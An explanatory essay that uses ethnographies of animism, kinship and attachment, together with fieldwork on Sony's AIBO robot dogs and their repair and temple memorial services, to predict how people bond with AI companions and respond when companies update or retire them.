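# What human bonds with spirits, robots and pets predict about attachment to AI

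## Ethnography, animism, kinship and attachment explained

An AI companion is an AI system that a user treats as a friend, partner or relative, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, China, had a companion called Scaramouche for about two years. He was a video-game character she talked to through the chatbot app Doubao, often for more than five hours a day. In July 2026, Doubao's owner, ByteDance, dropped the feature behind such characters as new Chinese rules on emotional dependence took effect. Li told Sixth Tone that the decision "effectively ended our relationship" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026).

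Losses like hers raise three questions. How does a person form such a bond? Does the bond make people resist when a company updates the system or shuts it down? Does it make them defer to the system, adopting its judgment in place of their own? For well over a century, anthropologists have described people who treat animals, objects and spirits as persons or relatives. In *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI, Cearns (2026) observes that dealings with chatbots can resemble dealings with pets or spirits. Judging whether the resemblance is close enough to predict anything requires defining a few terms that everyday English uses loosely.

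### What fieldwork can show

An ethnography is a study in which a researcher lives among a group of people, or follows them closely, and records what they do and say. In *The Stuff of Kinship*, Carsten (2018) describes doing this on the Malaysian island of Langkawi in the early 1980s. She lived with a foster family, spent long hours in their house and the neighbours' houses, and ate far more rice than she was used to. People told her that the body turns rice into blood, and remarked approvingly that her skin was getting darker and that she was putting on weight. She pieced together the local theory of kinship herself, from meals and visits and from noticing who lived next door to whom.

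Ethnography can show how a tie forms and what it means to the people in it, but not how common it is. The anthropologist Nurit Bird-David studied a group of fewer than 70 Nayaka, forest hunter-gatherers in South India, and her findings can't be used to estimate how common such ties are among people in general. Some researchers try to get round this problem by choosing their few interviewees at random or by looking for a "representative" neighbourhood. Small (2009) concluded in *How many cases do I need?* that these methods, borrowed from survey research, do not achieve what the researchers want from them. Part of the trouble is that small samples give imprecise estimates. If ten out of twenty randomly chosen users of an AI system grieved after an update, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

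Ethnographers now also work online, sometimes with a single person. Anna Hollis, a doctoral researcher at Queen's University Belfast, recruited "Andrea" from a forum for users of the companion app Replika and corresponded with her from May to October 2025. Andrea had lost her companion Xander to a software update after six months, according to A11y Paradise, a website of research summaries. Such correspondence can follow one loss in great detail, but the researcher depends heavily on what the participant chooses to report.

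Another limit is that most fieldwork observes relationships during only one period, so a forecast based on it needs later evidence from other sources. In the late 1990s, Carsten studied reunions between adult adoptees and their birth relatives. She noticed that something as small as a Christmas card might keep open the chance of a closer relationship later, but she never found out whether it did.

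### Animism and personhood

In 1871 Edward Tylor, the founder of academic anthropology, made "animism" a technical term for the belief in souls and spirits, which he thought was mistaken. He argued that early people saw the dead in dreams, compared living bodies with corpses, and inferred that each person had a soul that could leave the body. Then, like children, they supposed that animals, plants and things had souls too. Tylor knew the peoples he wrote about only from reading. Bird-David (1999), in *“Animism” Revisited*, points out that he did observe spiritualists during a month investigating séances in London, and argues that he attributed their division of body and spirit to everyone else.

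Stewart Guthrie is a modern defender of the idea that animism is an error. He argues that evolution favoured people who see living agents too readily, because mistaking a boulder for a bear is much less dangerous than mistaking a bear for a boulder. Bird-David replies that if uncertainty produced this habit, people would talk about things as if they were alive mostly when they could not make out what those things were. In fact, they do so more often and more consistently with things they know well, such as the plants they grow, the cars they love and the computers they use.

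Bird-David builds on Irving Hallowell, who worked among the Ojibwa of northern Canada in the 1930s and found that their category of "person" included human persons, animal persons and wind persons. She argues that the Nayaka make other beings into persons "as and when and because" they keep up relations with them, rather than first deciding that a hill is a person and then behaving politely towards it. Animism in this later sense means treating some animals, objects or places as persons with whom one has social relations.

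The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animism* distinguishes animism from the doctrine that mind is everywhere in nature, since an animist may hold that one odd rock has an inner life and that the rocks around it have none. Swancutt (2019), in *Animism*, describes an elderly Yukaghir hunter in Siberia who counted animals, trees and rivers as people because they move, grow and breathe, but not stones, skis or food. Some Yukaghir explain the difference by the number of souls each thing has. This is a belief about inner nature, much as Tylor described, so the relational account fits some cases better than others. Swancutt defines animism by the attribution of sentience, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions communities that seem to deal socially with non-human persons without crediting them with any inner states. A definition based on social dealings is more useful for studying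 AI because it leaves open what a user believes about the machine.

Personhood, then, is the standing of someone whom others address and answer, and to whom they owe something. Nonhumans can have it too. It differs from consciousness and from legal rights, so a user can treat a chatbot as a person while denying that it feels anything. For Cearns, talking to AI as if it had intentions is likewise a practical way to bring something unfamiliar into social life and find out what it can do.

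### Kinship that people make

Carsten found that people on Langkawi could become kin by living and eating together, as well as by birth or marriage. Villagers believed that people who eat rice from the same hearth come to share blood, and that a foster child who stays long enough will grow to look like the foster parents. The Nayaka used kinship terms for anyone with whom they regularly shared space, things and tasks, including the visiting anthropologist.

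Sahlins (2013) gathered many such cases under the phrase "mutuality of being", meaning that kin take part in each other's existence. People can become kin in this sense by sharing a name or food, or by surviving danger at sea together. Carsten accepts the idea but thinks it makes kinship sound too warm, since families also exclude and coerce. She adds that kinship comes in degrees, growing stronger with daily contact and weaker with distance and rare visits. Following the anthropologists Jeanette Edwards and Marilyn Strathern, she notes that people in English families usually let a tie lapse gradually and without paying it much attention, whereas Li's tie did not end gradually.

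### Attachment and its four markers

Attachment is a narrower idea than kinship, and it comes from psychology. John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed it to explain how infants use their caregivers. It means a bond to one particular other, and it has four markers, which the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* sets out in an account of work by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas:

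- **Proximity maintenance:** the person wants to stay close to the other, physically or psychologically.
- **Separation distress:** the person suffers when the other is lost or out of reach.
- **Safe haven:** the person turns to the other for comfort under stress.
- **Secure base:** the person draws enough security from the bond to go off and deal with the world.

Much affection falls short of this. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, complain that robotics researchers have used "attachment" and "bonding" for liking a robot, trusting it, or continuing to use it. They propose that anyone who claims to have found attachment or bonding should first answer four questions about the particular person and machine.

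1. Is there a tie at all? It has to outlast the first few weeks of novelty and matter to the person, who must seek contact freely and show distress at a real interruption.
2. Is it selective? The person must prefer this machine to a matched alternative.
3. What does the machine regulate? Stress hormones or heart rate, for instance, might settle faster when it is there.
4. Does it provide security? The person must seek it out under stress, or explore more confidently when it is available.

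Different sets of answers give six classifications.

| Classification | Questions a study must answer with yes | Where the published studies fall |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 1, 2 and 4 | None |
| Affective social bond | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| Affiliative preference | 1 and 2 | Owners who paid for repairs to a robot dog instead of taking a working replacement |
| Affectional tie | 1 | Users grieving a discontinued companion app |
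| Non-specific regulation | 3 only | Care-home residents who shared two robot seals |
| No relationship to classify | None | Short laboratory sessions that scored closeness or engagement |

The rows are empty more because tests haven't been done than because tests failed. Hardly anyone has offered a user a matched substitute, and the studies with good bodily measurements lack good evidence of a relationship. Khan and Blagrove also apply their entry condition unevenly. They credit families who kept a home robot for four years with an affectional tie, although nobody had taken the robot away and observed distress. They deny one to toddlers who spent five months with a classroom robot, partly because that study had not assessed distress either. Still, the questions are good and separate attachment from several things that look like it.

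Habitual phone use shows that a person needs the phone, but it is weak evidence of attachment to a companion that runs on it. People can also like and trust any pleasant or reliable device, and would transfer those feelings to a better one. Bonds with media figures are harder to classify. The HBS AI Institute contrasts AI companions with celebrities and inanimate objects, which offer only a one-way ("parasocial") relationship, whereas a chatbot responds to the individual user. That difference is real, but one-sidedness does not by definition rule out attachment. Khan and Blagrove cite research by Pehr Granqvist and colleagues, who argued that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment. Those criteria depend on whether the person goes to the other for comfort and draws security from it, which most fans do not do with a film star.

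De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four markers. Two supporting findings are that Replika users include the companion in routines such as bedtime, and that in one study they rated their relationship with it as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. These findings are evidence of proximity and emotional importance, but neither shows a person under stress choosing this companion over another, or coping better afterwards because it was there.

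### Why a companion can change while the app stays

With a chatbot, it is not obvious what the "particular other" is. The user knows a persona, the character she recognises and names. The model is the trained system that produces this persona by generating text, using stored memories and a set of instructions the user never sees. The app is the program she uses to reach the persona. In an update, the developer replaces the model with a newer version or changes other parts of the system, and the persona may then keep its name but have a different manner. In a model retirement, the developer withdraws a model from use.

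These parts can fail separately. Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, kept running after ByteDance removed its companion feature. Anthropic retired the Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2025 but kept its assistant Claude running. Users held a funeral for the retired model, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) lists model updates, safety interventions and platform shutdowns among the ways relationships with AI companions end. According to a forum summary of that research, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, many users distinguish the companion from the company, model or infrastructure that hosts it.

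This makes the test of selectivity awkward to apply. Khan and Blagrove suggest giving people their original robot and an identical one, with the shared history left in place, erased or copied across. Someone bonded to a particular robot should prefer the original even when the copy has all the memories. The original robot can be identified by its body, but a user could not tell apart two copies of a persona running on the same model with the same history. When ByteDance gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, Sixth Tone found that they doubted the characters would be the same after the move. Their doubt was about the persona, which is probably what most users of software companions are attached to. Someone who would follow a persona to any system that preserved it may still be attached in the full sense, even though the robot test would show only that she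 likes a character.

### Drawing a prediction from an analogy

Japanese owners have taken robot dogs to a Buddhist memorial service, and Claude's users held a funeral for a model. To predict attachment to AI from this similarity, we have to identify the feature the two cases share, explain how it produces the behaviour in robot dog owners, and consider differences that might prevent the same behaviour in AI users.

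A foster child in Langkawi and the user of an AI companion both spend much of their ordinary life with someone they are not related to by birth. In Carsten's account, small daily acts, none of them important alone, strengthen the tie over time. Applied to AI, this predicts that a bond will deepen over months of regular contact with one persona, and that this contact will matter more than whether the user thinks the machine is alive. The prediction is an inference from Carsten's work, which was about houses and rice. It could be wrong for at least two reasons. First, the villagers thought that shared food became shared blood, and a chatbot does not eat. If their bonds depended on this idea of a common substance, hours of talk may not be a substitute. Second, members of a household need one another, while a companion needs nothing from its user, although De Freitas notes that many are presented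 as if they did. Evidence that long-standing daily users are no closer to their companions than newcomers would count against the prediction.

Most ethnographers never wrote about AI, so nearly all predictions about it from their work are inferred. But Khan and Blagrove do predict that a language model, an animated character on a screen and a robot that nobody can touch will affect the user's body in the same ways, and that a huggable robot will add only touch.

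They are also unusually explicit about where the comparison with human bereavement fails. When a company retires a model, they write, there is no illness beforehand, no growing distance and no chance of reunion, and every user loses the companion at the same moment, without warning. Parts of this are too strong, because a company can reverse an update and Doubao's users had three months' notice. Predictions that rest on the suddenness of the loss will therefore hold for only some shutdowns.

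## What fieldwork on animism says about treating things as persons

In the Ojibwa language, the word for stone is grammatically animate, as are the words for thunder, kettle and pipe. In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), Irving Hallowell describes asking an old Ojibwa man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and answered, "No! But some are." If he thought only some stones were alive, he must have distinguished them by something other than a general belief about stones.

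### Why only some things become persons

Hallowell concluded that the Ojibwa had no doctrine about stones. Like him, they didn't expect an ordinary stone to move or speak, but they didn't rule it out, and they judged each case by experience. The old man had seen a big round stone roll around the tent behind his father during a ceremony. The onlookers attributed its movement to his father's power, so they didn't regard the stone as a person. In another case, a white trader dug up a boulder in his potato patch and told John Duck, who led another kind of ceremony, that it must belong to Duck's ceremonial pavilion. Duck bent down and quietly asked the boulder whether it had ever been there, and said afterwards that it had told him no. Hallowell infers only that Duck treated this stone as a person, not that the Ojibwa regard stones in general as persons.

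A stone could also lose its powers. Chief Berens owned a boulder with contours like eyes and a mouth. People said that in his great-grandfather's time it opened its mouth when tapped with a new knife, and there was medicine inside. It no longer did so by the time Hallowell knew Berens.

Bird-David found similar selectivity among the Nayaka and described in more detail what sets the chosen things apart. A woman called Devi had been digging for roots when, she said, a stone "came towards her". Another woman was resting under a tree when a stone jumped into her lap. Both women took their stones home to live with them, while the many other stones in the area were just stones to the Nayaka. The Nayaka call such a being *devaru*, which Bird-David translates as "superperson". An elephant that looked straight into a man's eyes as it passed him was a devaru, but one that another man heard in the forest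 and avoided was only an elephant. The difference, in her account, is whether the animal and the human respond to each other.

The Nayaka come to know their human neighbours in the same way, describing a man by how he behaves towards them, for instance as "Mathen who listens attentively". Bird-David uses these cases to argue that people first have dealings with a being, and it then comes to count as a person.

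*How persons become things* is a later study of the Nayaka, after they had added farming and herding to hunting and gathering. It found that they treated both forest and domestic animals as fellow beings on some occasions and as objects on others, depending on who approached the animals, when and why. Someone who uses a chatbot for tax forms in the morning and talks to a named companion at night would be doing something similar.

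### How people keep an invisible person present

Every year or so, each Nayaka village holds a gathering that lasts two days and the night between. Men go into trance and speak as devaru, and everyone else talks, teases and bargains with them. The Nayaka complain that the devaru have not looked after them properly, and the devaru ask for more offerings, more dancing and an earlier start. Somebody has to keep the conversation going, and in the heat of the day or deep in the night, people do so grudgingly. Bird-David sometimes listened to the devaru so that the others could get on with their chores.

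The devaru who come back year after year grow more distinct. People recognise one because it always asks for wild fowl, and another because it waves a knife. Others are so indistinct that few people can identify them, and those few may disagree. A devaru's distinct character therefore comes partly from many earlier conversations.

Tanya Luhrmann, an anthropologist who has studied American evangelicals, describes comparable work in *How God Becomes Real* (2020). She starts from the idea that belief alone does not make God feel present. Believers have to practise by talking to God in their minds about everyday things, imagining scenes from scripture in detail, and learning which of their own thoughts to treat as possibly God's. In an experiment, she assigned some Christians to several weeks of prayer rich in imagination and others to recorded lectures on the Gospels. Those who prayed reported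 more vivid mental images and more moments of sensing something that was not materially there.

A chatbot supplies the words that a believer has to listen for, so an AI companion should come to feel present with much less training. Luhrmann's work still suggests that if two people spend the same number of hours with a companion, the one who imagines its day, gives it a history and includes it in the household routine should find it more real. This is an inference, since she was writing about prayer.

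Alfred Gell's *Art and Agency* (1998) describes a quicker process, in which people infer an intention behind an object when something happens to them through it. Gell wrote that if his Toyota broke down at night, far from home, he would blame the car itself and not the mechanics who serviced it. He called such artefacts secondary agents because the agency people find in them derives from human beings. His theory explains brief episodes better than bonds, since cursing a car does not make anyone attached to it. It is more useful for understanding blame. When an AI companion responds less warmly after an update, its user could blame either the persona or the company, and Gell's reasoning allows for both.

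### Hunters who laugh at their spirits

Rane Willerslev worked among the Yukaghirs of northeastern Siberia, who follow strict etiquette when they kill a bear. They tell the carcass that a Russian killed it, and they poke out its eyes while croaking like a raven so that the bear will blame a bird. Willerslev (2012), in *Laughing at the Spirits in North Siberia*, recalls an old hunter who was doing this when his younger partner shouted to the bear not to be fooled and told it the old man's full name. After a moment's shock, both men laughed helplessly. Then the old man, still laughing, told his partner to build the platform for the bear's bones.

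Willerslev admits he left several incidents like this out of his books because they threatened his aim of taking animism seriously. Other ethnographers may have done the same, which would make animists look more solemn in the published record than they are.

He concludes that the hunters doubt the spirits' authority, but not that they doubt the spirits' existence. They doubt it because of a rule about sharing. Yukaghirs must share what they have with anyone who has less, and they demand game from the spirits under the same rule. If they followed it fully, a spirit that had run short could demand the hunter's life in return. So they trick the spirits as well as honouring them, and the jokes remind them not to take the official rules too far, though they still perform the rituals.

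A user's jokes about her "robot boyfriend" are therefore poor evidence that she isn't attached to it. The Yukaghirs also show that people can deal with a non-human person for a lifetime without doing whatever it wants, so someone attached to an AI won't necessarily defer to it.

In a case closer to AI, from the United States, Hales (2019), in *Animating Relations*, followed a woman called Erin for nearly five years after the death of her mother, Patricia. Erin made a simple form on her phone and filled it in whenever something reminded her of Patricia. She called the entries "mom sightings". "I'm not an animist!" she joked to Hales, but she also said she wanted to take seriously the idea that her mother "kind of lives in that weird water bottle over there". Her case shows that someone can disown animism and still keep up a practice like this. We can learn little from it about how a bond begins,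 because Patricia, unlike any chatbot, had been a living person whom Erin loved.

### One self in several bodies

An Ojibwa man was crossing a lake by canoe when a small bird settled on his mast, which birds do not normally do. He was convinced it was his dead grandchild. Hallowell explains that for the Ojibwa a person has an enduring inner part, which includes will, memory and speech, and an outward form that can change. This is why a grandchild can return as a bird and a sorcerer can prowl as a bear.

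Philippe Descola made this pattern the definition of animism. In *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2006), he proposes that people everywhere distinguish an inner self from a body, and can judge any other being by whether it resembles them in either respect. In animism, the other being has a similar inner self but a different kind of body. In naturalism, which he associates with the modern West, other beings have the same kind of physical make-up but no inner self. His other two types are totemism, in which both are alike, and analogism, in which both differ. He reports that animists often describe bodies as clothing that a being can put on or take off.

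If this idea applies to AI, users will probably treat a persona as separable from the model that produces it. If ByteDance or OpenAI withdrew the model, users would probably try to move the persona to another one before accepting that it was gone. None of the ethnographers discussed here made this prediction.

The idea that users of AI companions move a soul from one host to another is hard to derive from Descola. Many users say that the machine has no inner self, which makes them naturalists by his definition, and people who deny that there is a soul cannot be trying to rehouse one. Hales offers a better explanation, drawing on the anthropologist Teri Silvio's study of Taiwanese fans who dress up as characters from a video puppet series. Most of them told Silvio that they were bringing the character to life again, with a human body in place of the wooden one. A character can move between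 hosts like this without anyone believing that the puppet had a soul.

The ethnographies differ on whether the persona survives the move. Eduardo Viveiros de Castro is known for his account of "perspectivism", an idea that Maciel (2024), in *Amerindian perspectivism*, credits jointly to him and Tânia Stolze Lima. Many Amazonian peoples hold that animals and spirits see themselves as human and live as humans do, but see different things from what we see. When a jaguar laps up blood, it sees manioc beer. According to Viveiros de Castro (1998), in *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism*, this difference comes from the body, since all souls are formally alike. The animal "clothing" that a shaman puts on gives him another creature's abilities, so it is more like a diving suit than a carnival mask. Many Amazonian peoples also distinguish a bare "true soul" from a soul of the body, which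 holds a person's memories and feelings.

Suppose a user moves a companion's name, history and instructions to a different model. If she reasons as the Ojibwa do, she should accept it as the same companion so long as it remembers her and talks as before. On the Amazonian view, a new body, in this case the new model, brings new habits and a new outlook, so the companion may well have become someone else. The users who doubted that their Doubao characters would be the same on Maoxiang were closer to the Amazonian view. The comparison is loose, because a model generates everything the persona says and so is as much like a mind as like a body.

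### The prediction from animism

Together, these studies support the prediction that a user's bond with an AI companion will grow through repeated contact with one persona, whether or not the user believes that it is alive. Carsten's work supports the same prediction. These studies also suggest that the persona must respond to that particular user, and that if the developer withdraws the model behind it, the user will try to move the persona to another host. Bird-David supplied the general mechanism and applied it to computers, but the rest is inferred.

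| What to expect of users | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| They grow closer to one persona over months of exchange | Newcomers are just as close, or long-standing users accept a fresh persona without minding |
| They can form a bond without believing that the AI is alive | Bonds appear almost only in people who already believed it was alive |
| They try to carry the persona to a new host | Most take whatever replaces it, or mourn it without attempting a move |
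| A statement that it is only a program changes little | Users who regularly see such statements form clearly weaker bonds |
| A change in how it responds changes a good deal | Users shrug off a new manner |

A one-time survey can't settle the first two rows. People who feel close to a companion will talk to it more, so a link between hours and closeness may run in either direction. Users may also come to think of a companion as alive because they have grown close to it, and a survey would then find belief and attachment together even if Bird-David is right. Her claim is about which comes first, so testing it means following new users from their first week and asking about both.

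The prediction must also allow for the many people who talk to chatbots daily and feel nothing for them. *How persons become things* offers an explanation based on the purpose for which people approach a thing. But this explanation can fit any result if researchers look at a user's purpose only after learning whether she became attached. To test it, they would have to record beforehand whether each user came for company or for help with work. If the explanation is right, they should find that exchange builds a bond mainly in users who came for company.

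### Why a reminder should do little

Ojibwa friends pressed Hallowell more than once to explain thunder, which they understood as the activity of great birds. He told them what he could about natural causes, but he wrote that his explanations "left their own beliefs completely unshaken". On another occasion, an old man in a tent heard a clap of thunder and asked his wife whether she had caught what was said, but she hadn't.

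Notices that tell users they are talking to a program will probably have little effect too, but for a different reason. Hallowell's friends did not accept what he told them, whereas most users of a companion app presumably accept that it is a program before they open it. If their bond comes from months of conversation and not from a mistake about what they are talking to, a notice won't end it. This argument does not cover users who are deceived, such as someone who thinks a human is typing the replies, because a notice could completely change that person's bond with the app.

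Hallowell's evidence also suggests that years among people who don't share a belief may weaken it when a lecture would not, or may at least change what people are willing to say. Some Ojibwa of his time said that the sorcerers who prowled as bears were only people dressed in bearskins. He took these statements as attempts to reconcile what they had learned at home with the disbelief they met among whites. Users of an AI companion face that kind of pressure when friends and family call the relationship absurd, but a line of text at the top of a screen exerts very little of it.

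If Bird-David is right, whether people treat something as a person depends more on how it responds to them than on what they know about it. The elephant in the forest was merely an elephant to the man who avoided it because the two did not interact. So a user should be able to read "I am an AI" every day without much effect, yet be badly shaken when the persona stops using her nickname or answers her like a customer-service agent.

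### Where the comparison is weak

In animist communities, people share their relationships with nonhuman persons. When an Ojibwa boy of about twelve said he had seen a Thunder Bird lying on the rocks, his elders were sceptical until a man who had dreamed of the bird confirmed the description. The Nayaka meet their devaru in front of the whole village, which judges how skilfully each performer brings them to life. An AI companion's user usually talks to it alone, and nobody else has met that persona. This could make the bond more fragile, because no one else supports it, or protect it from the kind of challenge the boy faced. The ethnographies don't show which, though the evangelicals Luhrmann studied do much of their praying in private and still learn how to pray from a congregation.

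Dealing with animist persons also brings obligations and dangers. An Ojibwa hunter had to treat the bones of his prey correctly, or the "master" of the species, itself a powerful person, would withhold the animals. Spirits who gave a boy power in a dream forbade him certain things in return. One boy, not satisfied with his first gift, insisted on dreaming of every leaf on every tree. He had the dream, and he died when the leaves fell. Viveiros de Castro writes that in Amazonia, a man alone in the forest who answers a spirit that addresses him as "you" risks turning into a being of its kind.

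A chatbot calls its user "you" in nearly every reply, and users answer without hesitation. It asks for no offerings unless its designers have made it ask, and it responds patiently to rudeness or neglect. Nayaka stones and elephants rarely respond to anybody, so a response sets a particular stone or elephant apart. Because chatbots respond to everyone, responsiveness alone cannot explain why a user becomes attached to one persona and not another. The persona's name, the remembered history and the private jokes would have to explain that. If the ethnographies are a guide, users should form few lasting bonds with a companion that remembers nothing, however warmly it talks.

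The anthropologist Alf Hornborg, commenting on Bird-David's article when it appeared, wanted to distinguish animism towards living things such as trees from what he called fetishism towards machines. He accepted that people can experience a machine as a person, but he shared Marx's worry that when goods and machines seem to have powers of their own, people lose sight of the human relations behind them. An AI companion's affection is partly the work of a business that profits when users stay. The companion also differs from the hill that the Nayaka talk to because a company designed it and can discontinue it.

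Ojibwa hunters depended on a third party, the masters of the animals, but they knew how to stay on good terms with them. Doubao's users had no similar way to stay on good terms with ByteDance. The fieldwork on animism is therefore little help in predicting how people will behave when the company that owns a companion takes it away, except to suggest that they will look for another host for it.

### Whether calling users animists explains anything

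Calling Li an animist does not explain why she talked to Scaramouche for five hours a day if the only evidence for her animism is that she talked to him. In *On the ontological scheme of Beyond nature and culture*, Sahlins argues that Descola's animism, totemism and analogism are all forms of animism, and that all of them are versions of the anthropomorphism that is "our own default scheme of things". If everyone tends to treat things as human, calling users animists cannot explain why some become attached and most do not.

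Loose use of the term "animism" has made matters worse. People have used animism to explain why the Japanese are supposedly at ease with robots, but that claim has to be judged on evidence about robots. *A(I)nimism* (2025) presents an installation in which a visitor places an everyday object before a "portal" and says "awaken". A camera photographs the object, a language model invents a personality for it, and the visitor and the object talk until the visitor says "goodbye". The designers hope to restore an animist sense of the world, but they report no study of the people who used the installation. They also reverse the order that Bird-David observed, because their object has a personality before anyone has dealt with it.

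The best reply is to give up the label and keep the mechanism, because the mechanism predicts something different from its main rival. If Guthrie is right that people see persons where they are unsure what they are looking at, users should treat a chatbot as a person most readily at first, and less as they learn how it works. Bird-David's account implies that they will treat it as a person more as they get to know it. A study could distinguish the two accounts by following the same users for a year and teaching half of them how language models generate text.

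Part of the prediction doesn't depend on anthropology. Psychologists could have forecast that people grow fond of whoever answers them attentively, and Bird-David herself traces this habit to social skills that all humans share. Fieldwork adds the less obvious claims that a bond doesn't require belief and that a person can outlast a particular body. The second claim has weaker support because the traditions it rests on disagree about what survives a change of body.

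## What fieldwork on robots says about repair, funerals and indifference

In January 2015, a Buddhist priest in Isumi, east of Tokyo, chanted for 17 broken robot dogs. Sony had stopped making the dogs in 2006 and repairing them in 2014, so they are a much closer precedent than Nayaka or Ojibwa stones for what happens when a company withdraws an AI companion. Robots have not always inspired such devotion, however. American soldiers grew fond of bomb-disposal robots but kept sending them towards bombs, and staff in a Japanese care home lost interest in the robots there.

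### How a product became a member of the family

Sony called its robot dog AIBO, which sounds like the Japanese word for "companion". The first 3,000 went on sale in June 1999 for 250,000 yen (more than $2,000) each and sold out in 20 minutes. Sony eventually sold over 150,000, according to *Fido funeral*, an AFP news report (Suzuki, 2018).

Sony's engineers wanted their robot dog to seem alive and be fun to have around. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes how the engineers rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Their second law replaced Asimov's requirement to obey with a requirement to love its owners, and their third let the robot be nasty to them now and then. The software took each dog through four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood. The engineers considered programming it to die as well, but decided this was a bad idea for an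 entertainment robot. Owners added death as a fifth stage themselves when the machines wore out.

Sony expected AIBO buyers to enjoy having advanced technology in their homes. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo did fieldwork among owners and found that they preferred dressing their robots, making them dance and taking them to meet other AIBOs. Kubo (2007) argues in *Technology as Mediation* that an AIBO became "a member of the family" partly because its artificial intelligence behaved erratically in an ordinary living room. In an English article with the same title, Kubo (2010) adds that what owners valued moved further from the engineers' expectations over time.

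In *Robot Companions* (2018), Gygi retells Kubo's account of a meeting in a community centre where an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and pushed its head through the paper. A developer would say the sensors had failed to register the screen as an obstacle. The owner ran to free the robot and blamed its reckless character. Other AIBOs didn't react to voices of a certain pitch, so when they ignored someone's request for a "paw shake", they seemed to dislike that person. Gygi concludes that owners saw a person in the machine when it resisted them, not when it obeyed.

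The AIBO owners in Kubo's fieldwork called the robot an "enigmatic existence" and did not say that it had life. This fits the prediction from animism that people can bond with something without believing it is alive. It also adds to that prediction, since an AI companion that always agreed with its user would rarely show her a character of its own.

### What owners did when Sony stopped repairing them

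Sony kept an "AIBO Clinic" open for about eight years after production ended. Emiko Norimatsu, who runs the repair company A-FUN with Nobuyuki Norimatsu, remembered owners who had thought an AIBO could not die, because it was a machine with replaceable parts, until Sony said it was ending the line. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed both Norimatsus, two robot makers and 13 robot owners for *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (2024).

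Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, founded A-FUN in 2011 to mend products that Sony no longer serviced. When a customer first asked for help with an AIBO, the staff had no plans or parts and had never worked on one. *Remembering AIBO* (Satō, 2016) reports that they took four months to get it working again. News of the repair spread, and orders came in from all over Japan.

Hideko Mori, 70, had owned her AIBO for about eight years when it stopped moving in May 2014. She wrote to a former Sony worker on the robot's behalf, asking whether it had to die because it could no longer walk. *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (Suzuki, 2015) reports that A-FUN returned it to her within two months, and that more than 180 other robots were in the queue.

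A repair could cost as much as $700, and A-FUN did not promise that it would work. Its staff left scratches alone because owners saw them as a record of their life with the robot and said it would be a different dog without them. This is good evidence of attachment to one particular machine, and it is why Khan and Blagrove concluded that owners who paid for repairs had a preference for a particular robot, which most studies of robots fail to show.

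These were only the owners who found the repair company A-FUN. According to Emiko Norimatsu, many disappointed owners threw out AIBOs that needed repair before A-FUN began its service. Some may have cared little about the robot, while others may have cared a good deal but thought nobody could fix it. Nobody counted these owners, so the AIBO case shows what committed owners do when repair is available but is much weaker evidence of what the average owner does.

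### The service of April 2018

Sony no longer made parts, so A-FUN had to take them from other AIBOs. It bought old robots in internet auctions until people began to donate theirs. Refurbishing one robot took parts from five or six others. Norimatsu and his colleagues were reluctant to dismantle machines that somebody had treasured, and wanted to pay their respects first. Ōi Bungen, the priest of the 450-year-old temple Kōfukuji, agreed to hold a memorial service. He held the sixth in April 2018, which Daniel White observed. White and Katsuno count 109 robots on the altar, while Suzuki reports 114, and neither explains the difference.

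Donated robots often arrived with letters giving their names and describing their lives. A-FUN's staff tagged each one with its family and home town, then arranged them on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, with their heads raised to look dignified. *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) reports that pliers replaced the usual offerings of fruit.

Ōi began by chanting rapidly from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits. He then moved down the row waving his prayer beads to free the spirits from their mechanical bodies, and sat to read a prayer dedicating the merit of the service to them. Priests of his sect usually take this prayer from the Lotus Sutra, but Ōi had written his own. In it he mentions the mathematician Norbert Wiener, dynamite and radium before claiming that living and lifeless things do not really differ. He thanked the guests and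 talked informally about what robots can teach people about life. Palro, a small humanoid robot, recited the closing sutra in a high-pitched voice, with two robot dogs assisting. Finally, A-FUN's employees packed the AIBOs into boxes and sent them to the service centre to be used as spare parts.

In their news reports, Suzuki and Burch both explain that the robots were donors of spare parts, and Burch mentions that A-FUN's employees stood in for the families. White and Katsuno found about fifty people in the temple and note that A-FUN's staff outnumbered the owners, so at most about two dozen owners were present, though a reader who sees photographs of a hundred tagged dogs will probably imagine a hundred grieving households. Most of those who had given up a robot said goodbye to it at home, when they mailed it.

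The service had a practical purpose, because A-FUN waited until afterward to take parts from a robot. Norimatsu told Suzuki that he wanted to return the souls to the owners, leaving a machine whose parts he could use. The company chose the word "donation" so that owners would not feel they were discarding their dogs. One owner asked A-FUN to help other AIBOs and described crying when saying goodbye.

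Some donors had inherited an AIBO from a parent and felt guilty about throwing it away, but were not grieving for it. The number of robots at the temple is therefore a poor measure of how many people were attached to one.

### Feeling and play

White and Katsuno went to Kōfukuji with an anthropologist's question about what people believed, and the priest, Ōi, made fun of it. "Thinking is boring!" he told White a week after the service. He said he had never understood the Buddhist teaching that mountains and trees have the Buddha-nature until AIBO let him feel it. He smiled and answered "Divine mercy," in English, when they pressed him on what about AIBO had done this.

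Ōi told Suzuki that "all things have a bit of soul", but he told Satō that AIBO is a machine without feelings that reflects the emotions of the people around it. His prayer refers to the spirit in the machine with a Japanese phrase that leaves open whether there is one. White and Katsuno think he enjoyed the contradiction and did not want to resolve it. Matsunaga, a media consultant and early buyer of companion robots, similarly told them that his possessions had spirit because he wanted to think so.

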